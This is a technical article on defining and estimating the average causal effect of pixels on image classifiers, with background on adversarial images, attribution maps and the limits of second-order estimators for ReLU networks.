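# The average causal effect of pixels on an image classifier's prediction, and what it explains about adversarial misclassification

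## Image classifiers, adversarial images and interventions on pixels

The average causal effect of a pixel measures how much an image classifier's output changes, on average over many images, when someone sets that pixel to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The measure comes from statistics, where it is used for a treatment's effect on a population. Plotting the effect of each pixel produces an effect map, which is meant to show which parts of an image drive the classifier towards a label. One reason to want such maps is that a change too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier give a wrong label, a failure researchers have studied for over a decade.

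### Classifiers and adversarial images

A digital image is a list of numbers. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a grey-scale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels is a vector $x$ with $hw$ entries between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has $3hw$ entries, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A classifier with $K$ classes is a function $Z$ that turns this vector into $K$ real numbers, the logits, which are the raw scores of the classes. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities,

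$$F_c(x) = \frac{\exp Z_c(x)}{\sum_j \exp Z_j(x)},$$

and the classifier's label is the class with the highest one. In a neural network, $Z$ is a chain of layers, and each layer typically multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training fixes the weights. After that $Z$ is an ordinary function, and anyone who holds the network can evaluate it at any image they like, including images that no camera would produce.

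Effects on a logit can differ from effects on a probability. The probability of "dog" can rise because the dog logit went up or because the logits of all the other classes went down. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated artificial images to represent a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they maximised the logit so that the search would concentrate on that class. Maximising the probability instead gave less visually striking results.

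An adversarial image is $x' = x + d$, where the classifier labels $x$ correctly and $x'$ wrongly, and the perturbation $d$ is small. The size of $d$ is measured with a norm, and Carlini and Wagner list the ones in common use. The $L_0$ norm counts the altered pixels. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $d$. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single entry, so an $L_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$ lets every entry change by up to $\epsilon$. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

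The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set

$$d = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the loss from training, a number that is high when the classifier gives the true label $y$ a low probability. One computes the gradient once, and then moves every entry of the image up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, whichever direction raises the loss. (For a targeted attack one uses the loss for the desired label and flips the sign.) With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, this was enough to change the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

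Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small perturbations suffice. If the score is $w^\top x$, a perturbation $d$ changes it by $w^\top d$, and choosing $d = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ makes every term of that sum positive. With $n$ pixels and weights of average size $\bar w$, the score moves by $\epsilon n \bar w$. Handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection have 784 pixels, so at $\epsilon = 0.25$ a typical pixel contributes $0.25\,\bar w$ and all of them together contribute $196\,\bar w$. On a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way. Even if that is only part of the explanation, it is a problem for explaining a misclassification one pixel at a time, because there may be no pixel with a large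 effect.

Stronger attacks are iterative. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, repeats the gradient-sign step with a smaller step size and projects the image back into the allowed set around $x$ after each step. Other attacks use a visible patch confined to one part of the image, whereas a gradient-sign perturbation covers more or less all of it. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) put a printed sticker on a table beside a banana, and the VGG16 network's prediction changed from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%.

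### Observing a pixel and setting it

Suppose two neighbouring pixels show the same white wall. Both are bright (value 1) when the sun is out and dark (value 0) otherwise. The sun is out in half of the photographs, and the classifier's logit is the value of the left pixel, so the right pixel has no influence on it.

Someone who sorts the photographs by the right pixel will find an average logit of 1 where it is bright and 0 where it is dark, and may well conclude that the right pixel is decisive. But if the same person opens every file and sets the right pixel to 1, the average logit stays at one half, where it was before. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

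$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x_{\text{right}} = 1] = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Z \mid do(x_{\text{right}} = 1)] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The left-hand expression describes what one expects after observing a value. The $do$ in the other marks an intervention, which removes the pixel's dependence on the sunlight and therefore on its neighbour. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an abstract version of this example to show that methods built on observation can attribute importance to an input that the function ignores. They also stress that an intervention on one input leaves the dependences among all the *other* inputs as they were. To compute an interventional expectation, one therefore overwrites the chosen pixel in real images and keeps everything else unchanged.

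This recipe assumes that pixels do not cause one another. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, defend the assumption for images by pointing out that a person can paint over one part of a picture without changing the neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels are alike because they share a hidden common cause, such as the lighting or the object they belong to. Janzing and colleagues give a more general argument, which seems safer to rely on. They distinguish the features of the real object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. One can overwrite any of those numbers regardless of what causes what in the scene, and the only causal fact one needs is that the inputs determine the output.

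For a yes-or-no treatment $A$ and an outcome $Y$, the average causal effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(A=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(A=0)],$$

which the University of Oxford's *Chapter 3 Causal Effects* describes as the difference between the average response if everyone received the treatment and if everyone received the control. For a pixel, a brightness value takes the place of the treatment and a baseline expectation takes the place of the control. The individual effect compares the two outcomes for a single case $u$. The website Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice writes it as $Y(1,u) - Y(0,u)$.

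In medicine, nobody can directly measure a drug's effect on an individual patient, because the patient either took the drug or did not, and the other outcome is never observed. UC Davis' *Chapter 1* treats this as the fundamental problem of causal inference. Comparing people who happened to take a treatment with those who did not does not solve the problem. In a worked example from the same notes, the outcome occurs in 54% of the treated and 43% of the untreated, although it would have occurred in exactly half of the population whether everyone or no one was treated.

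A classifier does not have this problem. One runs the network on image $u$, changes pixel $i$ to $a$, runs it again and subtracts:

$$Z_c(u \text{ with } x_i = a) - Z_c(u).$$

Evaluating the classifier twice on the same image, with only one pixel changed, gives the exact effect of that change in that image. Medical researchers work with averages because they can't measure individual effects. That reason doesn't apply here, so averaging over images needs some other justification.

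### Setting, masking and restoring

Experimenters overwrite pixels for different purposes, and the results are easy to misread if one loses track of which purpose it was.

An experimenter sets a pixel to a chosen value $a$, in one image or in every image of a collection, and records the classifier's output. The outputs for different values of $a$ show how the output depends on that pixel, for instance whether the "dog" logit rises as the pixel gets brighter.

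Masking is meant to remove information. The experimenter replaces a pixel, or more often a whole region, with a fill value such as black and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In an early example, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a sensitivity analysis that occluded portions of an image to find which parts matter for the classification. Masking with a fixed colour is the same operation as setting pixels to that colour, but here the fill has to represent missing information, even though black is itself a colour.

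Restoring requires a pair of images, the clean $x$ and the adversarial $x' = x + d$. The experimenter starts from $x'$ and resets the pixels in a region to their clean values, which removes the perturbation $d$ only in that region. If the classifier then predicts the correct label, the misclassification depended on that part of the perturbation.

Suppose a classifier's logit is linear in the pixels, and an attack raises a pixel with weight 0.01 from its clean value of 0.9 to 0.907. Masking the pixel with black in the adversarial image lowers the logit by 0.00907, while restoring its clean value lowers the logit by 0.00007, about 130 times less. Nearly all of the masking effect therefore comes from the pixel's original brightness, not from the attack.

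### Maps from gradients and activations

Effect maps have older competitors, which researchers compute from the network's derivatives or from its internal activity.

Simonyan and colleagues define gradient saliency as the absolute value of the derivative of a class's logit with respect to each pixel at one particular image, $M_i = |\partial Z_c / \partial x_i|$. For colour images, they take the largest of the three channel values. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that the individual effect of raising a pixel by a small amount, divided by that amount, approaches this derivative as the amount shrinks to zero.

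Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare the image with a baseline image $\bar x$, often an entirely black one. The method follows the straight line from baseline to image, adds up the derivatives along the way, and multiplies by how far the pixel has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar x_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar x + t(x - \bar x))}{\partial x_i}\, dt.$$

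Here $F$ is whichever output is being studied, and the values for all pixels sum to $F(x) - F(\bar x)$. The formula is still a standard starting point, for example in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which considers paths other than the straight line.

Class activation maps are computed from the last convolutional layer of a convolutional network, near the output. This layer holds a stack of coarse grids, each of which shows where in the image some visual pattern occurs. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) weights each grid $f_k$ by its contribution $w_k^c$ to class $c$ and adds them up, $M_c(p) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(p)$ at grid position $p$, then enlarges the result to the size of the image. This method requires a network in which the logit for class $c$ is the sum of $M_c$ over all positions. *Grad-CAM*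 (2016) uses gradients to extend it to more kinds of networks.

### Where the causal approach came from

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, objected that maps of this kind have only a limited causal interpretation. They held that explaining a decision means stating what change to the input would alter the output or leave it alone. They therefore built a causal model of a network's activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute. Because a single neuron is hard for a person to interpret, they first compressed the activations into a smaller set of "concept" images, then switched these off at random and recorded the effects further along in the network. In a network trained on photographs of pedestrians, a concept image that matched a person's outline had an expected causal effect of 0.097 on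 the classification, while one that matched feet had an effect below 0.001.

Two papers followed in February 2019. In one, Chattopadhyay and colleagues moved the intervention from the inner layers to the inputs. They treated the network as a structural causal model, in which a fixed function determines each variable from its causes, and eliminated the hidden layers by substitution so that the output depended directly on the inputs. They then defined the average causal effect of an input at a given value, and tested it on flower measurements, synthetic sequences, flight-recorder data and a generator of handwritten digits. They did not try to explain an image classifier's label. In the digit experiment the pixels were the outputs, and they left convolutional networks to future work.

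Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced adversarial images to this line of work in *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking*. They treated both pixel masking and adversarial noise as interventions, and used chest X-rays, pictures of clothing and ordinary photographs. They took their measure from Harradon and colleagues, so they report the effects of features inside the network on its prediction while the input is masked or under attack. The two 2019 papers share Pearl's notation but measure different things, and neither averages the effect of an input pixel over a collection of images to explain why an attack succeeds.

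## How the average causal effect of a pixel is defined and computed

A network computes thousands or millions of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the prediction. The average causal effect (ACE) that Chattopadhyay and colleagues define includes none of these numbers, so their first step is to eliminate them while keeping the causal interpretation of the network.

### From the network to a single function

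The first step is to treat the network as a structural causal model. Such a model consists of variables, functions that link them, and unobserved outside causes whose values follow a probability distribution. All of the randomness comes from these outside causes. A feedforward network (one without loops) already fits this description. Its neurons are the variables, and each neuron is a fixed function of the neurons in the layer before. Only the input pixels have outside causes.

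To remove the hidden layers, one begins at the output and replaces every neuron in the last hidden layer by its formula in terms of the layer before. Repeating this until only pixels are left gives

$$y = f(x_1, \dots, x_k),$$

where $y$ is the output of interest, for instance the logit for "dog", and $k$ is the number of pixel values. This is ordinary composition of functions, so $f$ gives exactly the same outputs as the network.

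The remaining question is how the other pixels behave when someone sets pixel $i$ to $a$. Since pixels are assumed not to cause one another, every path between two of them in the causal graph runs either back through a shared cause or forward through an output. Setting pixel $i$ cuts the arrows that lead into it, which closes the backward paths. The forward paths carry no dependence in the first place, since two things don't become correlated merely by having an effect in common. So the other pixels keep the distribution they had in the data, and

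$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = a)] = \mathbb{E}_{x_{-i}}\big[f(a, x_{-i})\big],$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for all pixels except $i$. The argument breaks down when inputs do cause one another. In some recurrent networks, for example, the output at one time step becomes an input at the next. Chattopadhyay and colleagues then have to simulate every sequence again with the changed value.

Statisticians called the right-hand side partial dependence long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, define it by the same average over the remaining features. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, which do not pass through any other input. Because the formula is the same, the statistical results on partial dependence also apply to pixels.

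### The baseline

The interventional expectation on its own is hard to read. A "dog" logit of 4.1 with the pixel set to white means little without something to compare it with. The comparison in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' definition is the average of the same expectation over all the values the pixel can take, from $l$ to $h$:

$$\mathrm{ACE}_i(a) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = a)] - \frac{1}{h-l}\int_l^h \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = t)]\, dt.$$

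(At one point their text describes subtracting the first term from the second, which would flip the sign of every effect. Their Equation 1 has the order shown here, and so does the restatement by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive ACE*.)

They think a point on the network's decision boundary, where the prediction is neutral, would be an ideal baseline. They avoid a fixed reference such as an all-zero input because earlier work found that it makes attributions depend on how one shifts and scales the data. The uniform average over $[l, h]$ assumes that a person is equally likely to set the pixel to any value in that range. Someone who knows more about the likely interventions can use another distribution or a single meaningful reference value.

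With the uniform baseline, the ACE of every pixel averages to zero over the pixel's range. For a linear classifier with weight $w_i$ and pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

$$\mathrm{ACE}_i(a) = w_i\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

A mid-grey pixel thus has an ACE of zero however large its weight, and black and white have effects of equal size and opposite sign. An effect map for a particular image shows each pixel's ACE at the value the pixel has in that image. A zero on the map can therefore mean either that the classifier ignores the pixel or that the pixel's value is near the middle of its ACE curve. Plotting the whole curve over $a$ distinguishes these cases, but a single picture cannot show a curve for every pixel.

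### A worked example

Take an "image" with two pixels and the output $f = x_1 x_2^2$. Over the data, $x_2$ has mean 0.5 and variance 0.05. The average of $x_2^2$ is the squared mean plus the variance, $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_1 = a)] = 0.30\,a.$$

The baseline is the average of $0.30a$ over $[0,1]$, which is 0.15. At $a = 0.9$, the ACE is $0.27 - 0.15 = 0.12$.

In the image $(0.9, 0.1)$, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2^2 = 0.01$. The derivative is about thirty times larger in most images, but here the second pixel is dark, which makes the first pixel's effect small. Dimming $x_1$ from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the output by 0.004 in this image and by 0.12 on average over the data. Both numbers are correct, but an effect map built from ACEs shows 0.12 for this pixel, even though the effect is much smaller in the image on which the map is drawn.

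The formula recovers the shape of the pixel's influence, a straight line through zero. According to *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), partial dependence recovers a feature's contribution up to an added constant if the function is the sum of a part that depends on the feature and a part that doesn't, and up to a constant factor if it is the product of two such parts. Here the factor is 0.30. A deep network is generally neither such a sum nor such a product, so the average curve may not match the pixel's curve in any single image.

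The effects of the pixels also don't add up to the output. Suppose that $x_1$ has mean 0.5. At $x_2 = 0.1$, the second pixel's interventional expectation is $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$. Its baseline is $0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.167$, because the average of $t^2$ over $[0,1]$ is one third, so its ACE is about $-0.162$. The two ACEs sum to $-0.042$. This equals neither the output for this image, which is 0.009, nor the output's difference from its average, which is $0.009 - 0.15 = -0.141$ if the pixels are independent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept this, arguing that the ACE measures the causal strength of each input separately and isn't a linear approximation of the network, so the effects need not add up.

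### Estimating the expectation by sampling

The direct way to estimate an interventional expectation is to carry out the intervention on $n$ images and average the outputs:

$$\hat{E}_i(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} f\big(a, x_{-i}^{(s)}\big), \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ outputs. The formula for the error assumes that the images are independent draws.

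Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept that this estimate is unbiased but expect its variance to be high because images have so many dimensions. They also object to the time it takes to run through the whole training set for every value of $a$. The worry about variance seems misplaced, because the standard error above and the variance formula that Heiß and colleagues derive depend only on the spread of the outputs and the number of images, not on the number of features. High dimension is an obstacle to summing over every combination of values that the other pixels could take, but sampling avoids that sum. The objection about time holds only if one uses all the training images.

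Using the same $n$ images for the expectation and the baseline further reduces the number of images needed. The ACE is a difference, so anything that an image contributes regardless of pixel $i$ cancels. Heiß and colleagues show that once a partial dependence curve is centred in this way, the remaining sampling variance comes entirely from interactions between the feature and the others. They centre on the feature's distribution in the data, but the argument also holds for a uniform baseline, so a single image would give the exact ACE of a pixel that had no interactions.

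Suppose $x_2$ in the worked example follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, which has the required mean and variance. The standard deviation of $x_2^2$ is then about 0.23. With 1,000 images, the estimated expectation at $a = 0.9$ has a standard error of 0.0065. The true ACE is 0.12, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.0075 if the baseline uses separate images and 0.0029 if it uses the same ones.

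The choice of images to average over is less obvious. Training images could bias the average, since the network has adapted to them. In Heiß and colleagues' simulations, this bias was negligible, and the larger number of training examples usually outweighed the theoretical advantage of held-out data.

### The second-order formula

Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace the many network runs with a calculation around one image. Let $\mu$ be the mean image, the pixel-by-pixel average of the training images, with entry $i$ replaced by $a$. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates $f$ near $\mu$:

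$$f(x) \approx f(\mu) + \nabla f(\mu)^\top (x - \mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top H\,(x-\mu).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(\mu)$ lists the first derivatives at $\mu$, and the Hessian $H$ is the table of all second derivatives there. Now average both sides over the images. The deviations $x - \mu$ average to zero, which removes the gradient term and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = a)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,m} H_{jm}\, C_{jm}.$$

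$C$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels, except that row $i$ and column $i$ are zero because pixel $i$ no longer varies. One can compute the means and covariances once from the training data and reuse them for every pixel and value.

In the worked example, $\mu = (a, 0.5)$ and $f(\mu) = 0.25a$. The second derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $2a$ and the variance is 0.05, so the correction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2a \cdot 0.05 = 0.05a$ and the total is $0.30a$. This result is exact because $f$ is quadratic in $x_2$. A real classifier isn't quadratic, so the second-order expansion is generally only an approximation. The mean of many photographs is also a grey blur, so the formula depends on the network's behavior near an image that may be unlike anything in its training data.

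The expensive part is $H$. For a 28 by 28 image it has $784^2$ entries, about 615,000, and computing it takes roughly one backward pass through the network per pixel. But the formula only needs a weighted sum of the entries, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues obtain this sum from the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. They write

$$C = \sum_r v_r v_r^\top, \qquad v_r = \sqrt{\lambda_r}\, e_r,$$

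where $e_r$ is an eigenvector of $C$ and $\lambda_r$ its eigenvalue. The sum of $H_{jm}C_{jm}$ then equals the sum of $v_r^\top H v_r$ over $r$, and each of these terms is the curvature of $f$ along one direction. To measure it, one moves a small step $\epsilon$ both ways:

$$v_r^\top H v_r \approx \frac{f(\mu + \epsilon v_r) + f(\mu - \epsilon v_r) - 2 f(\mu)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

On a network with four hidden layers trained on MNIST, this shortcut took 0.04 seconds per computation, compared with 3.04 seconds for the exact Hessian. If one computation covers one pixel at one value, then computing ten values for each of the 784 pixels takes about five minutes instead of six and a half hours. The approximate second-order terms agreed almost perfectly with the exact ones. This confirms that the shortcut reproduces the formula, but testing the formula itself would require comparing it with plain sampling.

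One eigendecomposition of the full covariance matrix $C$ is enough for all pixels, since setting entry $i$ of every $v_r$ to zero has the same effect as setting row and column $i$ of $C$ to zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a step size of $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, so dividing by $\epsilon^2$ multiplies any rounding error by $10^{12}$. In single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, the error would be larger than the result.

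### A curve through the computed values

Each of these estimators gives the expectation at one value of $a$, but the baseline requires integrating it over the whole range from $l$ to $h$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compute the expectation at evenly spaced values in that range and fit a polynomial in $a$ to the results, which they call a causal regressor. They choose its order by Bayesian model selection, with a prior that discourages needlessly wiggly curves. The baseline is then the exact integral of the polynomial over the range, divided by $h - l$. Once the polynomial is fitted, estimating the expectation at a new value of $a$ takes almost no computation. In the worked example, the fit would be the line $0.30a$.

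The fit also gives a predictive variance, and they recommend computing more points where it is high. This variance measures how well the polynomial follows the points. If the second-order formula misplaces the points, a smooth curve can pass through all of them with a small variance and still be wrong.

### How many network runs a map takes

The table shows the number of runs needed for a full map of a grey image, with ten values of $a$ per pixel. Plain sampling uses 1,000 images. The exact Hessian takes about $k$ backward passes for each pixel and value. The eigenvector shortcut takes $2k + 1$ evaluations. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe it as three forward passes, but two of those are batches with one image per eigenvector.

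| Estimator | 28 by 28 (784 pixels) | 224 by 224 (50,176 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 1,000 images | 7.8 million | 502 million |
| Second-order formula, exact Hessian | 6.1 million | 25 billion |
| Second-order formula, eigenvectors | 12.3 million | 50 billion |

The number of runs is only a rough guide to time, because hardware can process a batch of images in parallel. This is presumably why the shortcut was so much faster than the Hessian despite needing more runs. Sampling benefits from batches in the same way, so it is fair to compare it with the shortcut by number of runs. The shortcut needs fewer runs only if the sampler would use more than $2k+1$ images, which is 1,569 for the small format and 100,353 for the large one. A pass through all 60,000 MNIST training images takes about 38 times as many runs as the shortcut. For photographs, the shortcut takes about 100 times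 as many runs as sampling with 1,000 images.

Colour widens the gap, because treating the three channels separately triples the number of runs for sampling but multiplies it by nine for the second-order formula. Memory also becomes a problem, since the covariance matrix of a grey 224 by 224 image has 2.5 billion entries, or about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. Keeping only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues would reduce the memory needed but add a further approximation.

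### Where the second-order formula fails

A more serious difficulty than the amount of computation is that Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume smooth activation functions when deriving the formula. Many image classifiers instead use the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, which has a kink at zero. A network built from linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that the space of images is divided into regions within which every logit is a linear function of the pixels. The second derivative of a logit is therefore zero everywhere except on the borders between regions, so the formula reduces to $f(\mu)$, the logit for the mean image with one pixel changed, and no longer averages over images.

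The error occurs even with a single unit. Let $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, with $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2$ uniform on $[0,1]$. The output is 0 when $x_2$ is below 0.5, which happens half the time. Otherwise it rises linearly from 0 to 0.5 and averages 0.25, so the true expectation is 0.125. The formula evaluates the unit at $x_2 = 0.5$, where the output is 0, and adds a correction of 0, so its estimate is 0.

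More generally, the true expectation is $a^2/2$ with a baseline of $1/6$, and the formula gives $\max(0, a - 0.5)$ with a baseline of $1/8$.

| Value of $a$ | True expectation | Formula | True ACE | ACE from formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0 | −0.147 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.042 | −0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.400 | 0.238 | 0.275 |

The error is largest where the mean image lies close to a kink. At $a = 0.5$ it lies exactly on the kink, where the second derivative doesn't exist and automatic differentiation software normally returns zero. The eigenvector shortcut does much worse there, giving an estimate of about 144,000, because its tiny step crosses the kink and the small difference is then divided by $\epsilon^2$. With $\epsilon = 1$, a step of one standard deviation, it would have returned 0.144, which is not far from the true value.

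Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in *SmoothHess*, where they wanted to measure interactions between input features. The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere, so averaging it over many random points near an image also gives zero. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that the curvature can be recovered with a generalised Hessian, which makes sense only under an integral. In the one-unit example, this generalised second derivative is an infinitely narrow spike at the kink, which an integral over $x_2$ includes but ordinary derivatives at sampled points miss.

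Using probabilities instead of logits brings back some curvature, because the softmax function is smooth. *Interpreting the predictions of neural network classification* (2026) shows that this curvature comes only from the output layer. Differentiating a ReLU network twice eliminates every term that contains a second derivative of a hidden layer. Second- and higher-order coefficients therefore add no information about the hidden layers beyond what the first derivatives give. The correction for a probability is nonzero but still omits the kinks inside the network.

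One repair is to replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta t})$, a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Torop and colleagues object that this smooths every internal neuron separately, which gives poor control over the result. They prefer to blur the network's output with a Gaussian, and prove that one can estimate the Hessian of the blurred function from ordinary gradients,

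$$H_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\Sigma^{-1}\delta\, \nabla f(x+\delta)^\top\big],$$

where $\delta$ is random noise with covariance $\Sigma$. Someone could put this Hessian into the second-order formula. It would be an odd thing to do, though, since it requires gradients at many sampled points around the mean image, and for a similar effort one can average the network's output over real images and skip the approximation.

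Chattopadhyay and colleagues used ReLUs in one experiment, a small network that classifies iris flowers from four measurements. The curves still looked sensible. Small petals favoured one species, medium petals another and large petals the third, in agreement with a decision tree trained on the same data. However, getting this order right is a weak test of the estimator, because the network would probably produce the same order if it were given the mean flower with a changed petal width.

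### Later estimators

Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, proved a relation between the ACE and gradients that also suggests a better estimator. The derivative of the average direct effect with respect to $a$ equals the average gradient,

$$\frac{d}{da}\,\mathrm{ACE}_i(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{-i}}\!\left[\frac{\partial f(a, x_{-i})}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

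The baseline is constant, so its derivative is zero. In the first worked example, the average gradient is 0.30, the slope of the line. In the ReLU example, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is 1 when $x_2 > 1 - a$ and 0 otherwise, so its average is $a$. Integrating this from 0 gives the correct $a^2/2$. Averaging first derivatives over the data therefore accounts for kinks that a second derivative at the mean misses.

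Kancheti and colleagues used the relation to train networks. They penalised a network when its gradients departed from the slope an expert expected, such as zero for a person's race in a network that predicts reoffending. For the "African American" feature, the error between the learned and intended effects fell from 0.055 to 0.016, and accuracy fell from 67.9% to 67.1%. They still used the 2019 estimator to draw the final effect curves.

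They also distinguish several effects that the 2019 definition doesn't separate. A controlled direct effect holds the other inputs at chosen values, and they average it over the data. A natural direct effect holds any input that $x_i$ influences at the value it would have had under the baseline. A total effect lets those inputs change with $x_i$. If pixels do not cause one another, changing one leaves the others unchanged, so the averaged effects are equal. The distinction therefore matters mainly for data such as medical or financial records.

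Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, estimate indirect effects, the effects that one input has through other inputs. An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so they add some, following a causal graph that the user supplies, and train them with the rest of the network. To estimate an effect, they set $x_i$, let the new connections update the inputs that depend on it, recompute means and covariances, and apply the same second-order formula. In a synthetic test, one input affected the outcome only through the other two. Their estimate of its total effect had an error of 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the 2019 method. Their network was also trained differently, so the lower error can't be attributed to the estimation method alone. The 2019 method leaves out indirect effects, which is correct for an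 ordinary trained network because it has none.

Reddy and colleagues also made the computation much faster. They stored means and covariances for representative training examples and looked up the nearest match. They replaced the Hessian with $J^\top J$, where $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives. On simulated flight data about parking brakes, the original formula took 64.5 minutes, the eigenvector shortcut took 20 minutes, and the lookup and Hessian replacement together took 0.004 minutes.

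Replacing the Hessian with $J^\top J$ looks doubtful, because $J^\top J$ is a standard approximation to the second derivative of a sum of squared errors, but the formula needs the second derivative of the output itself. For a linear output the true correction is zero, but $J^\top J$ adds half the output's variance when pixel $i$ is fixed. It doesn't fix the estimate for ReLU networks either. In the one-unit example at $a = 0.9$, it moves the estimate from 0.400 to 0.442, further from the true 0.405.

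### What researchers have computed for images

The only image experiment in the 2019 paper treats pixels as effects rather than causes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST. This model compresses each digit into a few latent variables and then redraws it from them. Ten of these variables were binary, one for each digit class, and ten continuous ones captured variation in handwriting. After training, they kept the half of the model that redraws digits and computed the average effect of each latent variable on the brightness of each pixel.

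For a switch, the baseline was the expectation with that switch off. Turning on the switch for a digit had a positive effect on the pixels where that digit's strokes lie. Each continuous variable was moved from −3 to 3 in turn, with the class held at 8. One variable rotated the digit, another changed its size, and the other eight had no visible effect. Images generated with the same settings matched these effects. The results support the definition in a case where the answer can be checked by eye. They provide little evidence about the second-order formula, because the generator's latent variables had a known distribution and the expectations could be estimated by sampling from it.

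For a network that takes MNIST pixels as input, the paper reports how long the shortcut takes and how well it agrees with the exact second-order term, but it doesn't include an effect map. It leaves convolutional networks, and how other baselines would change the results, to future work.

Later work on image classifiers used the definition but did not fill this gap. Wang and colleagues split a classifier into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and a final part that turns the features into a label. They computed the ACE of each feature on the label and trained the network so that images of the same class had similar lists of effects, to help it handle unfamiliar kinds of images. Because they intervened on the encoder's features, they did not compute an effect for any individual pixel. Kancheti and colleagues list *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*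 (2020) among the other papers that follow the 2019 definition.

*Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation* (2021) also deals with pixels and a class, but uses "average causal effect" for a different quantity. A selector network picks a set of pixels in each image, for example 30% of them. The individual effect is the probability of the class given the selected pixels minus the probability given randomly chosen ones, and these effects are averaged over the validation images. The tests used pairs of classes, such as the digits 3 and 8 or birds and trucks. A high score means that the selector finds more informative pixels than random choice would. The score doesn't measure how the output changes when a given pixel gets brighter, and because the selected set differs from image to image, it isn't the average effect of any particular pixel.

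## What averaging over other images gains and loses

Computing a pixel's ACE requires choosing where the other pixels' values come from, and this choice affects the result. Averaging over other images may also not make sense when the aim is to explain what happened in one image. Most of the work on these issues concerns tabular data, and some of the arguments lead to different conclusions for pixels.

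### Marginal and conditional averaging

The ACE as defined so far sets pixel $i$ to $a$ in every image of a collection, including images where the pixel had a very different value. This is marginal averaging. Conditional averaging uses only the images in which pixel $i$ already has the value $a$:

$$\text{marginal: } \mathbb{E}_{x_{-i}}\big[f(a, x_{-i})\big], \qquad \text{conditional: } \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid x_i = a\big].$$

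The two agree when pixel $i$ is independent of the other pixels, which in photographs it practically never is.

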